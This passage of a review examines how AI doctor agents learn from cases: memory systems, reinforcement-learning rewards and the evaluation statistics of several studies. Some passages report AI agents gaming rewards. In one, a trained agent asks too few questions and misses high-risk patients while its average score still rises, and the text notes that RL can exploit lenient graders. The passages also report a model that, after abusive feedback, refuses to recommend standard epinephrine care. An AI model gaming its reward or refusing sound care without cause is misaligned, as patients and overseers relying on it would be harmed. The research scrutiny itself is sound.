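The candidate list is the most obvious help. A doctor agent in the January 2025 version works in one department, which has about 16 diseases on average, and its prompt lists the diseases to consider. It may propose another disease if none of them fits, but in this simulation it should rarely need to. A real doctor has no such list and can't be sure that the patient has come to the right department. Someone with chest pain may have a heart attack, a pulmonary embolism, acid reflux or a panic attack, which belong to four different specialties.

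The first version also makes the doctor agent's task easier by limiting it to one test per patient. A real doctor often orders a cheap test first and uses the result to decide whether a more expensive or risky one is worthwhile. The doctor must also judge when to stop testing. The agent never has to plan a sequence of tests or decide whether it has enough evidence, and it can't waste time or money on further tests. It doesn't have to question the patient either.

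The practice patients also resemble the test patients very closely, because the same program wrote both from the same encyclopedia entries. The first version had 10,000 practice patients across eight diseases, and the January 2025 version had 20,000 across about 16 diseases in each department, so both had about 1,250 patients per disease. By the end of training, a doctor agent has probably stored hundreds of correct cases of almost any disease in the test.

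Under those conditions, a doctor agent could score well by copying the diagnosis of the most similar stored patient, without any medical reasoning. This is called nearest-neighbour classification, and a simple program can do it without a language model. Li and colleagues don't report how accurate such a program would be on their test patients. If it reached 90%, most of the improvement would come from finding similar patients rather than from the rules or GPT-3.5's use of them.

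The approach is still in use. Tairex, a company that grew out of the same Tsinghua University institute, trains its AI doctors on millions of artificial patients generated from medical guidelines and literature, according to Ma (2026) in *多智能体协同生态系统将构建医生分身智能体*. Ma's figures come from the company.

*OpenHospital* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a newer simulation, gives an idea of what happens when these advantages are smaller. The paper criticises most earlier simulations for using "textbook" cases with clear symptoms and easy diagnoses. Its simulated patients can have any of 583 diseases or 467 pairs of diseases, and reveal their history only when asked specific questions. The 38 doctor agents can consult one another. After each case, they compare their tests, diagnosis and treatment with the correct answers, and keep what they learn for later patients.

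Over 22 batches of about 500 practice patients, diagnostic accuracy rose from 48.11% to 57.34%. The doctor agents started well below Agent Hospital's average of 76.98% and improved half as much, although they used Qwen3-Next, a much newer model than GPT-3.5. The share of their tests that matched the standard list for the case rose from 45.05% to 61.31%. This measure penalises unnecessary tests but not missing ones, so a doctor agent can improve its score by ordering fewer tests. A language model's rating of the treatment plans rose only from 58.49% to 61.52%.

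Liu and colleagues changed too many things at once to show which change made learning harder. Their doctor agents had to ask questions, and a diagnosis counted only if it matched the record exactly. The agents also had far fewer similar patients to learn from. If the practice patients were spread evenly, there were about ten for each disease or pair of diseases, compared with about 1,250 per disease in Agent Hospital. With so few examples, a doctor agent can't rely on finding a nearly identical patient in the case base. It needs rules that hold for patients it hasn't seen, the kind that MedAgent-Zero's original test did least to select.

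## Other ways for a doctor agent to learn from cases

MedAgent-Zero is one of several ways to use past cases to improve diagnoses. A builder can also keep a text memory but store different information in it, or train the base model by reinforcement learning.

### Memories that hold more than an answer

MedAgentSim also has two stores, but it fills them from whole consultations. If the diagnosis is right, the program saves the full conversation. If it is wrong, the doctor agent reflects on the mistake and tries again. The program saves the insight from that reflection if the second attempt succeeds, and discards the case if it fails.

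The program apparently retrieves similar cases only after the doctor agent has finished questioning the patient. The cases can therefore help the agent interpret the facts it has gathered, but they can't help it decide what to ask, which a saved conversation could otherwise do. Several doctor agents then reason through the case step by step and vote on the diagnosis.

Almansoori and colleagues added these features one at a time on 106 cases built from MedQA. With Llama 3.3 as the base model, the memory raised accuracy from 59.4% to 65.1%, or six more correct cases. With the smaller Mistral 24B, it raised accuracy from 47.2% to 51.9%, or five more. The most impressive result was on 288 hospital cases, where the whole system raised Llama 3.3's accuracy from 36.8% to 79.5%, but they don't report how much of that gain came from the memory.

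The second attempt has the same weakness as MedAgent-Zero's original test, because the agent tests its new insight on the same patient that the insight came from. A peer reviewer warned that the system could spread errors stored in its memory if no clinician oversaw it. Almansoori and colleagues answer several other criticisms in their published reply, but not that one.

*Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DxEvolve, a system that writes a lesson after every practice case, whether or not the diagnosis was right. Each lesson describes the kind of patient, recommends which tests to order and in what sequence, and gives a rule for weighing the findings. The model that writes it receives the correct diagnosis, automatic feedback on the tests, and the tests the real doctors ordered.

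One lesson came from the case of a woman with pain on the right side of her abdomen, vomiting and chills. She had had abdominal surgery before, and the doctor agent concluded that scar tissue was blocking her bowel. She actually had cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder. The lesson is to order an ultrasound first, to add a CT scan only if the ultrasound is inconclusive, and not to assume a blockage because of past surgery. According to the lesson, gallstones with local tenderness strongly suggest that the gallbladder is the cause.

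MedAgent-Zero and MedAgentSim would have kept nothing from this patient if the agent had failed their test. DxEvolve always keeps something from a difficult case, but it doesn't test a lesson before storing it, so an error in the hospital record can go straight into its memory.

Another difference is that the doctor agent can search this memory during a consultation, just as it can examine the patient or order tests. The agent describes its current understanding of the case, and the program returns the lessons that match best. These lessons can change which test the agent orders next.

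Ren and colleagues built the memory from about 2,000 patients with acute abdominal pain at a Boston hospital and tested it on 400 others. They then used the same lessons, without adding any, on 293 patients from the Chinese PLA General Hospital. They used recent base models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7. The table gives the average gains in accuracy, apparently in percentage points.

| Test patients | Gain over an earlier diagnostic agent | Gain over DxEvolve without its memory |
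|---|---|---|
| Boston, 400 patients | 11.2 | 9.1 |
| China, diseases in the memory, 243 patients | 10.2 | 5.0 |
| China, diseases not in the memory, 50 patients | 17.1 | 4.5 |
| China, original Chinese records | 11.9 | 6.3 |

The last column measures what the agent learned from cases. Most of the 17.1-point gain for new diseases comes from the way DxEvolve organises a consultation, which doesn't depend on its memory. The remaining 4.5 points are weak evidence of learning, because one more correct urinary tract infection diagnosis per model would produce a gain of that size. Only 11 of the 50 patients with new diseases had a urinary tract infection, but the average gives them as a group the same weight as the 39 with a liver abscess.

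The Boston result is much firmer, although all the patients had one of four diseases. Nearly all the improvement came from the first 1,000 practice patients, which added 9.0 points, while the next 1,000 added 0.9. When the memory corrected a wrong diagnosis, lessons from failed cases were especially common among those retrieved. This supports keeping a lesson from every failure, including those that MedAgent-Zero would discard.

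### How training reaches an early question

In reinforcement learning, the doctor agent practises on simulated patients, and a training program adjusts the agent's weights after each batch of consultations instead of storing written lessons. At each turn, the agent receives the opening complaint and everything that has been said or reported since. It can then ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis. The disease remains hidden, so researchers call the problem a partially observable Markov decision process.

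In the simplest version, the doctor agent receives a reward only after the diagnosis. The training program then has to estimate whether a question asked ten turns earlier contributed to that reward. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), does this by running several consultations with the same patient and comparing their rewards.

Suppose a doctor agent consults eight times with a breathless patient who has a pulmonary embolism. In four consultations it asks about a swollen leg, and it reaches the right diagnosis in three of those. It does so in only one of the other four. If the reward is 1 for a right diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.5, so each successful consultation is 0.5 above average and each failed one is 0.5 below.

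GRPO makes everything the doctor agent wrote in the better consultations more likely and everything it wrote in the worse ones less likely. It raises the likelihood of the question about the leg three times and lowers it once, so the agent will ask that question more often. For a question about hay fever that appeared in two successes and two failures, the increases and decreases would cancel out.

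With only eight consultations, a useless question can easily appear in more successes than failures by chance, and the training program will then reward it too. Such accidents tend to cancel out over thousands of patients, which is one reason this kind of training needs so much practice. The method also can't reinforce a good question that the model never asks, so developers usually begin by training the model to imitate some good consultations.

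### What happens when tests cost too much or too little

A reward that pays only for the right diagnosis gives the doctor agent no reason to stop testing. Developers can subtract a charge for each test:

reward = 1 if the diagnosis is right, otherwise 0, minus *c* × number of tests.

Suppose an agent would be right for 60% of patients with no tests, 80% after one, 90% after two, and 92% after three. A fourth test would not improve accuracy. The table shows the average reward for stopping at each point.

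| Tests | Correct | No charge | *c* = 0.03 | *c* = 0.15 | *c* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | **0.60** |
| 1 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.77 | **0.65** | 0.55 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.90 | **0.84** | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 92% | **0.92** | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 92% | **0.92** | 0.80 | 0.32 | −0.08 |

A test is worth ordering only if it raises the chance of a right diagnosis by more than the penalty for ordering it. With a penalty of 0.03, the agent should stop after two tests. At 0.15 it should stop after one, and at 0.25 it should guess from the complaint without testing. With no penalty, it has no reason to avoid the useless fourth test.

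Even the 0.03 penalty, which looks sensible, can lead an agent to miss serious illness. Suppose the third test adds two points because 2% of patients have a rare and dangerous disease that only this test reveals. An agent that skips the test gets a higher average reward but misses all of those patients. If the reward for finding that disease were 3 instead of 1, the test would add 0.06 on average, which is more than the penalty, and would be worth ordering.

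The same arithmetic applies to the utility score in MedEvoEval, which Zhang uses for evaluation, not training. Each test lowers the score by about 0.053, counting the turn it takes, while a fully right diagnosis adds 0.30. To make up for that loss, a test would have to raise the chance of a right diagnosis by almost 18 percentage points, unless it also improved the marks for evidence or treatment. An agent trained with this score as its reward would probably order very few tests.

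*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) reports this kind of shortcut in training. The study used artificial cases simple enough to calculate the best sequence of questions, and deducted 0.03 per question. In the diagnostic task, the best strategy asks 3.9 questions on average. MedGemma-4B asked 2.5 before training and 1.8 after training with a reward only at the end, yet its average score rose from 0.251 to 0.285.

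In one high-risk case of abdominal pain, the best strategy gathers four findings and starts emergency treatment, for a reward of 0.83. The trained agent most often asked one question and admitted the patient to hospital, for a reward of 0.17. The average can rise despite such failures, and the test set contained too few high-risk cases (only two) to show how common they are.

Murphy and Saenz then added a reward for questions that reduce uncertainty, measured by entropy. If two conditions are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69. If an answer changes the probabilities to 90% and 10%, the entropy falls to 0.33. The reward is this reduction, about 0.37, multiplied by a weight, λ. When λ is 0.1, the reward is 0.037, slightly more than the penalty for asking the question.

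With λ at 0.2, this raised the average score on the diagnostic task to 0.313 across three training runs. The agent still asked only 2.1 questions, so it mainly learned to ask better ones. The researchers varied λ in another task, choosing the dose of a blood thinner, with one run for each setting. The best strategy in that task asks 2.8 questions.

| λ | Questions per case | Average score |
|---|---|---|
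| 0 | 1.40 | −0.012 |
| 0.03 | 1.24 | −0.010 |
| 0.1 | 2.67 | −0.036 |
| 0.2 | 4.10 | −0.091 |

At 0.1, the agent asked roughly the right number of questions but scored slightly worse than when it asked hardly any. Good questions can add little to the score in this task, and an answer can reduce uncertainty without changing what the doctor should do. Murphy and Saenz suggest rewarding questions for how much they improve the decision instead, though that is harder to calculate.

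### Practising on generated test results

*Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a doctor agent called DiagAgent in a simulator called DiagGym. The simulator is a language model trained on 114,239 hospital records covering 4,897 diseases. When the agent orders a test, the simulator generates a result based on the patient's history, the final diagnosis and any earlier results. This avoids a problem in AI Hospital, which reports no abnormalities when a test is missing from the patient's record.

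Three physicians reviewed generated test results for 100 patients. A majority judged DiagGym's results medically consistent in 95% of cases, compared with 54% for DeepSeek-V3, a general model. DiagGym also took about half a second of GPU time per result, while DeepSeek-V3 took about a minute. Speed matters because the agent needs a new result each time it tries a different test.

DiagAgent first imitated 1,000 hand-picked cases to learn the format, and then practised on 15,324. Its reward had three parts:

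- 1 point for the right diagnosis.
- Up to 0.5 points for choosing the same tests as a reference list drawn from the patient's real record.
- 0.1 points for finishing within 12 turns.

Ordering a test carries no direct penalty, but the second part indirectly penalizes tests that aren't on the reference list. If the list has four tests and the agent orders those four plus four others, its F1 falls from 1 to 0.67 and it loses 0.17 points, or about 0.04 per extra test. The agent loses these points even if an extra test was sensible and the real doctors didn't order it.

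The table shows the results for the version built on Qwen2.5-7B, over 750 new patients from the same hospital database.

| Training | Turns per case | Match with reference tests (F1) | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 10.1 | 16.9% |
| Imitating reference cases | 8.0 | 39.7 | 45.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, no reward for tests | 4.5 | 32.8 | 60.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, with reward for tests | 5.5 | 43.9 | 61.5% |

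The reward for tests made the agent's choice of tests much more like the real doctors' but hardly changed its diagnostic accuracy. Builders have good reason to keep the reward if they want the agent to order tests as doctors do, but could leave it out if they care only about the diagnosis.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning scored about 16 points higher than those trained by imitation, but some of this advantage may come from familiarity with the simulator. DiagGym supplied the patients' test results in this evaluation, and only the agents trained by reinforcement learning had practised with it.

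A separate evaluation used recorded results, so quirks in DiagGym's answers can't explain the scores, but it asked for only one next step at a time. On cases from three outside sources, the larger DiagAgent-14B got 92.6% of diagnoses right, against 87.1% for GPT-4o, and chose a relevant test more often (65.3% against 52.1%). When it had to manage whole cases from these sources, with DiagGym supplying the results, its accuracy was 63.8%, against 60.1% for Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since overtaken.

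DiagAgent, too, learned only to diagnose. In a case of ruptured ectopic pregnancy, it ordered the right tests and quickly found the cause, but it didn't call for resuscitation or alert a surgical team, neither of which its training rewarded.

### Learning to question a patient

DiagAgent receives the patient's history at the start, so it learns to choose tests but not to take a history. *Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes DoctorAgent-RL, which practises the conversation with the patient. Its base model, Qwen2.5-7B, first imitates 1,000 dialogues and then questions a patient agent while a separate evaluator scores the consultation. According to Murphy and Saenz, the feedback covers the diagnosis, the information obtained and whether the agent followed the consultation's rules.

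Each practice consultation has a random limit on its length, which teaches the agent to ask important questions first because it may have few turns. A penalty for each question also encourages brevity, but the developer has to guess how large it should be.

Two related systems, Doctor-R1 and Baichuan-M2, differ mainly in their practice patients. According to a comparison in *ResidencyRL*, Doctor-R1 trains with a patient agent that runs on Qwen3-8B. Baichuan-M2 uses patients based on medical records, and a language model writes the marking criteria for its consultations. Tailored criteria can reward more than a correct diagnosis, but the agent can also learn to exploit the preferences of the model that wrote them.

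Google's AMIE learned partly through self-play, in which one model plays both doctor and patient. A critic commented on the simulated doctor's replies, the doctor tried again, and the developers trained the next version on the improved conversations. This method changes the weights by imitation and needs no numerical reward, but it depends on how well the critic judges consultations. EvoPatient improves both the doctor and patient agents without changing any weights. Du and colleagues let the doctor agents store experience as well as the patient agent, because better questions make the patient agent's practice more efficient.

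### Choosing between a memory and new weights

Building a memory takes less computing than training a model. DxEvolve needs one practice consultation and one written lesson per patient, and it works with an existing model. DiagAgent ran five consultations per patient in each round of training, on 32 data-centre GPUs, after its developers had trained the simulator. Small training experiments need much less computing than that. Murphy and Saenz trained their 4-billion-parameter model in six to eight hours on two compact machines. Once the system is in use, a memory can require more computing than a small trained model, because it lengthens every prompt, while the trained model needs no retrieved cases.

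The choice between training and memory also depends on the base model. Ren and colleagues found that two specialised medical models often failed to follow DxEvolve's format for requesting tests, so they could evaluate these models only on complete files. A memory is of little use to a model that can't carry out a consultation, but training can teach it the format.

An advantage of written lessons is that a specialist could spot bad advice and correct or delete it. For example, one DxEvolve lesson covers pancreatitis in patients who have had their gallbladder removed. If an ultrasound finds no stones but the liver tests remain abnormal, the lesson recommends ERCP, a procedure in which doctors pass a scope into the bile ducts. ERCP can itself cause pancreatitis, and many doctors would order a safer scan first. DxEvolve also records which case each lesson came from and whether the agent diagnosed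 that case correctly, so if some records turned out to be faulty, a hospital could find any lessons drawn from them.

Developers can't correct a fault in a model's weights by deleting a sentence. They can return to an earlier version and lose everything the model has learned since, or train it further and hope to correct the fault. Murphy and Saenz tried further training on a model that had seen too few high-risk cases. With the added reward for informative questions, its average score on those cases rose from −0.285 to 0.092, but its score over all cases fell from 0.337 to 0.236.

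Either method can teach a doctor agent the peculiarities of its practice cases. Reinforcement learning is probably more likely to do this, because it tries many behaviours and strengthens whatever scores well, including behaviours that exploit an unrealistic patient or a lenient grader. DxEvolve avoids invented patients by practising on real records, but it can still learn one hospital's habits. On diseases it had already encountered, its memory added 9.1 points in Boston and 5.0 in China, so about half the benefit may have depended on the hospital where it learned.

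## Checking whether the learning carries over to new cases

Agent Hospital's doctor agents became much better at diagnosing simulated patients, but the same program generated both the practice and test patients. Li and colleagues therefore also tested the agents on real exam questions from MedQA, although these don't test how well a doctor runs a consultation.

### Agent Hospital's exam results

The best-known result comes from the May 2024 version, in which the doctor agent, with GPT-4 as its base model, answered 67 of 72 MedQA questions correctly (93.06%). Li and colleagues had used GPT-3.5 to select the questions on respiratory diseases, the only diseases their simulated hospital covered at the time. The best rival method, MedAgents, in which several agents discuss each question, got 66 right. With so few questions, the doctor agent's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 85% to 97%.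 Li and colleagues point out that human experts score about 87% on MedQA, but that figure refers to a different set of questions.

The doctor agent had two kinds of memory in this test. Its case base came from medical documents, and only the rules in its experience base came from simulated patients. The table shows how many of the 72 questions it got right with each.

| Memory | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
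|---|---|---|
| None, with step-by-step reasoning | 53 | 62 |
| Rules from simulated patients | 55 | 65 |
| Cases from medical documents | 59 | 66 |
| Both | 61 | 67 |

The 55 is a correction. The published table gives 79.39%, which is impossible with 72 questions, while the accompanying text implies 76.39%.

When the agent already had the documents, adding the rules from simulated patients led to two more right answers with GPT-3.5 and one more with GPT-4. With GPT-4, the rules helped slightly more without the documents, so the documents probably contained much of the same information.

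Li and colleagues also measured accuracy as practice increased. GPT-4 got 66 questions right with the documents alone, and 66, 64, 65 and 67 when it also had rules from 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 patients. The rules from the first 6,000 patients therefore made no difference or did slight harm, and those from 8,000 added one correct answer. Their curve shows a rise of five questions because it starts at 62, GPT-4's score without any memory.

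The choice of settings is also a problem. Li and colleagues tried retrieving between zero and ten cases and rules, and kept the numbers that worked best on these 72 questions. They also chose the rules from 8,000 patients, rather than all 10,000 in their practice set, because that version beat every rival. Some settings will score a question or two higher by luck, and choosing the best one afterwards makes that luck look like learning. A lead of one question is too small to rule this out.

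The January 2025 version used all 1,273 questions in the MedQA test set.

| Base model | Without memory | With memory | Right answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.22% | 92.22% | 1,123 to 1,174 | 51 |
| o1-preview | 95.05% | 96.15% | 1,210 to 1,224 | 14 |

This is much stronger evidence. GPT-4o made about a third fewer mistakes with the memory, and a gain of 51 questions is very unlikely to be luck. The gain for o1-preview is less certain, because the totals don't show how many right answers the memory changed to wrong ones. If it corrected 34 answers and made 20 others wrong, for example, the gain could still be due to chance.

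The doctor agents in this version had also learned from medical documents, so the totals don't show how much the simulated patients contributed. MedQA also leaves little room for improvement, since o1-preview without a memory missed only 63 questions.

### When practice and test cases share a source

Testing the doctor agent on new patients from the same generator is circular, because the new patients share the generator's mistakes. Suppose the model that writes Agent Hospital's patients wrongly gives almost everyone with influenza B a stomach ache. After thousands of these patients, the agent would learn that a stomach ache suggests influenza B. Its accuracy on the test patients would rise, because those with influenza B would have stomach aches too. Accuracy would rise just as much if the rule were true, so the higher score doesn't show whether it is.

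An independent test needs cases from another source, with answers that the generator didn't write. Researchers should also fix all the settings before the test and run the same agent on the same cases without its memory. Without that comparison, they can't tell how much of the agent's score comes from learning and how much from its base model.

DxEvolve, the system that writes a lesson after every practice case, comes closest to meeting these conditions. Ren and colleagues found that its memory still helped at the Chinese hospital, though only a little over half as much as in Boston. Accuracy was lower at the Chinese hospital than in Boston for appendicitis and cholecystitis but higher for pancreatitis, perhaps because the two hospitals investigate and document these diseases differently.

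Ren and colleagues also report that DxEvolve scored 90.4% on 80 Boston cases, against 88.8% for doctors, a difference of about one patient. DxEvolve's result is more impressive because it had to request its evidence, while the doctors had complete files. But this comparison doesn't show how much the memory contributed either.

### How MedEvoEval scores a consultation

Zhang designed MedEvoEval to measure learning from one case to the next. The doctor agent starts with a brief complaint and has ten attempts at an action. It can choose among four:

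- Ask the patient a question, which the patient agent answers from the patient's part of the file.
- Request a test by its exact name. An ordinary program looks up the result, so no language model can invent one.
- Call a consultant for advice. Zhang switched this off in the memory experiments.
- Finish, by submitting a diagnosis, the evidence for it, a management plan and follow-up.

A manager agent then marks the answer. The diagnosis score *D* has five levels from 0 to 1. The evidence score *E* is the share of expected points that the doctor agent mentioned, less half a point for each false or unsupported one. The plan score *P* works the same way but deducts a full point for anything unsafe. Neither can fall below zero. The overall outcome score is

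*S* = 0.5*D* + 0.3*E* + 0.2*P*.

The utility score also takes account of what the consultation cost:

*U* = 0.6*S* − 0.2(*T*/10) − 0.1(*N*/3) − 0.1*R*.

*T* is the number of turns, including failed actions, *N* is the number of tests requested, and *R* is the share of those tests that returned nothing.

GLM-5, the best of the four models that Zhang compared, averaged 0.572 for diagnosis, 0.614 for evidence and 0.759 for the plan. Its outcome score was 0.286 + 0.184 + 0.152 = 0.622. It took 4.463 turns and requested 2.225 tests per case, and on average 5% of its tests returned nothing. Its utility was therefore

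0.373 − 0.089 − 0.074 − 0.005 = 0.205.

The maximum is 0.6, for a perfect answer without a single question or test, so 0.205 is better than it looks.

| Model | Diagnosis fully right | Outcome *S* | Turns | Tests | Tests returning nothing | Utility *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 37.5% | 0.622 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 5% | 0.205 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 26.3% | 0.579 | 5.7 | 2.6 | 19% | 0.128 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 15.0% | 0.378 | 8.0 | 0.9 | 1% | 0.036 |
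| Qwen-Turbo | 10.0% | 0.304 | 5.7 | 1.4 | 8% | 0.014 |

Formatting errors partly explain Qwen3.5's low score. It submitted at least one unusable action in 71 of its 80 cases, and each unusable action used up a turn. In a separate comparison, Zhang used a program to repair the formatting without changing the medical content. Qwen3.5's outcome score rose from 0.339 to 0.461, but the ranking of the four models did not change.

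Zhang also gave two of the models the complete files for the same 80 cases. Qwen-Turbo got 28.8% of diagnoses fully right, nearly three times its rate in consultation. Kimi-K2.5 got only 12.5% fully right, less than half its rate in consultation, but its average diagnosis score rose from 0.506 to 0.581, evidently because more of its answers were nearly right. The share of fully right diagnoses can therefore be misleading on its own.

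### What the memory was worth on new cases

The memory experiments used Qwen-Turbo, the weakest of the four models. After each case, the manager agent, which has the right answer, could write short rules such as "if chest discomfort worsens with exertion, ask about cardiac risk". Before each later decision, the program retrieved up to three rules that shared distinctive words with the current case.

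Zhang ran the same 500 cases four times, once without a memory and three times with a memory that kept growing.

| Pass | Diagnosis fully right | Outcome *S* | Utility *U* | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 9.2% | 0.246 | −0.040 | 6.1 |
| First pass, starting with an empty memory | 13.6% | 0.261 | −0.029 | 6.3 |
| Second pass | 27.6% | 0.377 | 0.050 | 5.7 |
| Third pass | 34.2% | 0.430 | 0.089 | 5.4 |

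Most of the improvement came when the agent saw the same patients again. By then the memory contained rules that the manager had written about those cases. Even with these rules, the agent got only about a third of the diagnoses fully right on the third pass.

In the fairer test, Zhang ran 200 new cases once without a memory and once with the memory from the third pass, and compared the results on seven measures. Even if the memory had no effect, each measure would have a 5% chance of looking statistically significant, and the chance of at least one false positive across seven independent measures would be about 30%. The Holm correction allows for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by seven, the next by six, and so on.

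| Measure | Without memory | With memory | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 6.645 | 5.730 | less than 0.001 |
| Utility *U* | 0.019 | 0.068 | 0.017 |
| Outcome score of 0.7 or more | 18.0% | 25.5% | 0.200 |
| Outcome *S* | 0.335 | 0.385 | 0.370 |
| Diagnosis not dangerously wrong | 56.5% | 63.5% | 0.370 |
| Diagnosis fully right | 26.0% | 29.5% | 0.711 |
| Tests | 1.305 | 1.355 | 0.711 |

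Only the improvements in turns and utility remained statistically significant after the correction. The difference in the share of cases with an outcome score of at least 0.7 did not, although its original p-value of 0.040 would have passed the usual threshold of 0.05 if Zhang had tested only that measure.

The two significant results also overlap, because utility includes a penalty for turns. Of the 0.048 gain in utility, about 0.018 comes from shorter consultations and about 0.029 from better answers, and the improvement in answers wasn't significant by itself. The best-supported conclusion is that the memory made the agent quicker without making it noticeably worse.

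The rise from 26.0% to 29.5% means seven more correct diagnoses in 200 cases. The true effect could plausibly range from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 10.5. The new cases were also easier than the original 500, since the agent without a memory got 26.0% of the new cases right but only 9.2% of the original ones. The memory added 25 points on repeated cases but only 3.5 on new ones, so the final scores of 34.2% and 29.5% don't show that most of the learning carried over.

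Even the new cases were not fully independent. They came from the same collection of exam questions, and the agent kept writing to its memory during the test, so earlier cases could help it with later ones.

In another experiment, Zhang tested whether the content of the rules matters by freezing the agent's memory and giving it either relevant rules or the same number of rules meant for other cases. Across 100 cases, the agent's diagnoses were fully correct 30% of the time with relevant rules and 25% with mismatched ones. The only significant difference between the two versions was that the agent ordered more tests with relevant rules, 1.50 per case instead of 1.22. Neither version differed significantly from the agent without a memory. The results favor relevant rules, but 100 cases are too few to establish whether the content matters.

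### Whether new lessons damage old ones

A doctor agent that keeps learning may get worse at cases it used to handle well. Backward transfer measures this. Zhang divided the 500 cases into ten stages of 50. For each of the first nine stages, the change is the agent's score on that stage after all ten stages minus its score when it first completed that stage. Backward transfer is the average of these nine changes. If the agent scored 0.30 on a stage at first and 0.28 at the end, the change for that stage is −0.02.

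The result was −0.0087 for the outcome score and −0.0099 for utility, so the agent did slightly worse on average, by less than a hundredth of a point on a scale where a perfect answer scores 1. The uncertainty range for the outcome score is −0.034 to 0.017, so the agent may have forgotten a little or nothing.

Severe forgetting would be surprising in this kind of system because MedEvoEval's memory never deletes a rule, whereas new training can overwrite what a model's weights encode. An old rule can stop helping only if newer ones take its place among the three in the prompt. That becomes more likely as the memory grows, and 500 cases may be too few to reveal it. In Agent Hospital's cardiology department, the marked drop in accuracy came only after 12,000 patients.

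Zhang also changed the mix of cases partway through a run to see how the agent would adapt. Its outcome score rose from 0.230 to 0.348, but an agent without a memory improved almost as much, from 0.238 to 0.345, so the new mix of cases was apparently just easier.

All these results depend on the manager agent's marking, so two physicians marked 80 answers without seeing each other's marks or the automatic ones. They separated the diagnoses that were right or mostly right from the rest. Cohen's kappa was 0.82 between the physicians, and 0.73 and 0.80 between the manager agent and each physician. The manager agent agreed with the physicians almost as much as they agreed with each other. On the full five-level scale, the physicians gave the same grade only 71% of the time.

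The physicians and the manager agent also agreed on which group of answers was better in 21 of 24 comparisons, including comparisons of answers with and without a memory. Two other language models marked 2,520 saved answers and ranked the four doctor models in the same order. The marking looks sound enough, and the main weakness of the memory results is the small number of new cases.

### When a memory makes the answers worse

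MedEvoEval's memory helped little with new diagnoses but did no clear harm. Other experiments show that a memory can lower accuracy if it fills up with mistakes. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* with EHRAgent, which writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records. They gave it 2,392 questions in sequence and varied which of its answers it kept as examples for later questions.

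| What the agent kept | Examples at the end | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 100 correct examples it started with | 100 | 16.9% |
| Every answer | 2,411 | 13.0% |
| Answers that a language model approved | 1,881 | 31.4% |
| Answers that matched the correct one | 1,012 | 38.9% |
| The same, minus examples that had rarely helped | 784 | 42.7% |

The agent closely imitates any stored example that resembles the current question. If the example is wrong, the agent tends to repeat the mistake, and if it then stores its own answer, the next question has two wrong examples. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation.

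The memory can still help when it contains errors. The language model approved about 1,780 answers, but the agent got only about 750 questions right, so more than half of the approved answers must have been wrong. Even so, the agent did almost twice as well as it had with its original 100 examples.

MedAgent-Zero follows the stricter policy of keeping only answers that match the hidden record in its case base. In a simulation, that record is always available, though it may be wrong. In a real hospital, the correct diagnosis may become known weeks later or never, so the agent would have to rely on something more like the language model's approval.

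The last row of the table shows a possible remedy for rules that turn out to be harmful. The program tracks how well the agent does each time it retrieves an example, and deletes the example if the results are poor. But this also requires reliable marking. When the language model did the marking for another agent in the study, which detects attacks on computer networks, the deletions lowered that agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%.

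Adding a memory can also reduce the accuracy of a model that already does well without it. In *Joint Optimization of Reasoning and Dual-Memory for Self-Learning Diagnostic Agent*, Li, Du and Guo (2026) had models choose the right diagnosis from 200 candidates. Adding a simple memory of recent cases lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 45.1% to 42.5%. The accuracy of a version already trained on similar cases fell from 72.1% to 56.3%.

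Li, Du and Guo's system, SEA, uses reinforcement learning to learn when to keep a case and when to condense it into a rule. It reached 92.5% accuracy, against 77.3% for the same model trained only to diagnose. They then ran SEA once through a series of emergency cases from a different collection, giving it the right answer after each one. Its accuracy rose by 35 percentage points, while models without this memory training gained at most about 3. Those models saw the same cases, so easier cases towards the end can't explain the difference.

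This is among the better evidence that a doctor agent can learn from new cases as it handles them, although choosing a diagnosis from a list is easier than making one unaided. Experts rated the clinical correctness of SEA's rules at 3.9 out of 5 on average, which suggests that some of the rules were questionable.

In *EvoClinician*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) set a harder task. The agent learns as it works through 915 real cases, but after each one it receives only a mark and a cost report, never the correct diagnosis. They report that their agent outperformed agents that only kept a memory. The test could make diagnosis too easy, though, because when a patient's file doesn't answer a question, the patient agent makes up an answer that fits the correct diagnosis. A doctor agent can therefore get useful clues by asking about things that aren't in the file.

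### Memories that are true but misleading

Even if every memory entry is accurate, a model can misapply one to a new case. In one conversation in *MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a model recommends epinephrine, the standard treatment, for a child with a severe allergic reaction. The user verbally abuses the model because the child has a rare heart condition that makes the drug dangerous. The model later has to treat another child, who was previously healthy and has had a severe reaction to a bee sting. It refuses to recommend epinephrine, although nothing in its memory indicates that the drug would harm this one.

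The abuse seems to matter more than the medical information. Across these tests, the model scored 66.4% for correctness with the abusive feedback and 91.1% when the researchers removed the abuse but kept the facts. Doctor agents don't normally receive insults, but an experience base consists entirely of lessons from mistakes. A rule that a drug or diagnosis was wrong for one patient could make an agent avoid it for others.

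All five memory methods in *MemTrapBench* scored lower on average than using no memory. With Gemini-3-Flash, the best method scored 71.2%, compared with 85.2% without memory. The researchers designed all 1,050 tests as traps, so the results show that memory can hurt performance, but not how often it would do so in a hospital.

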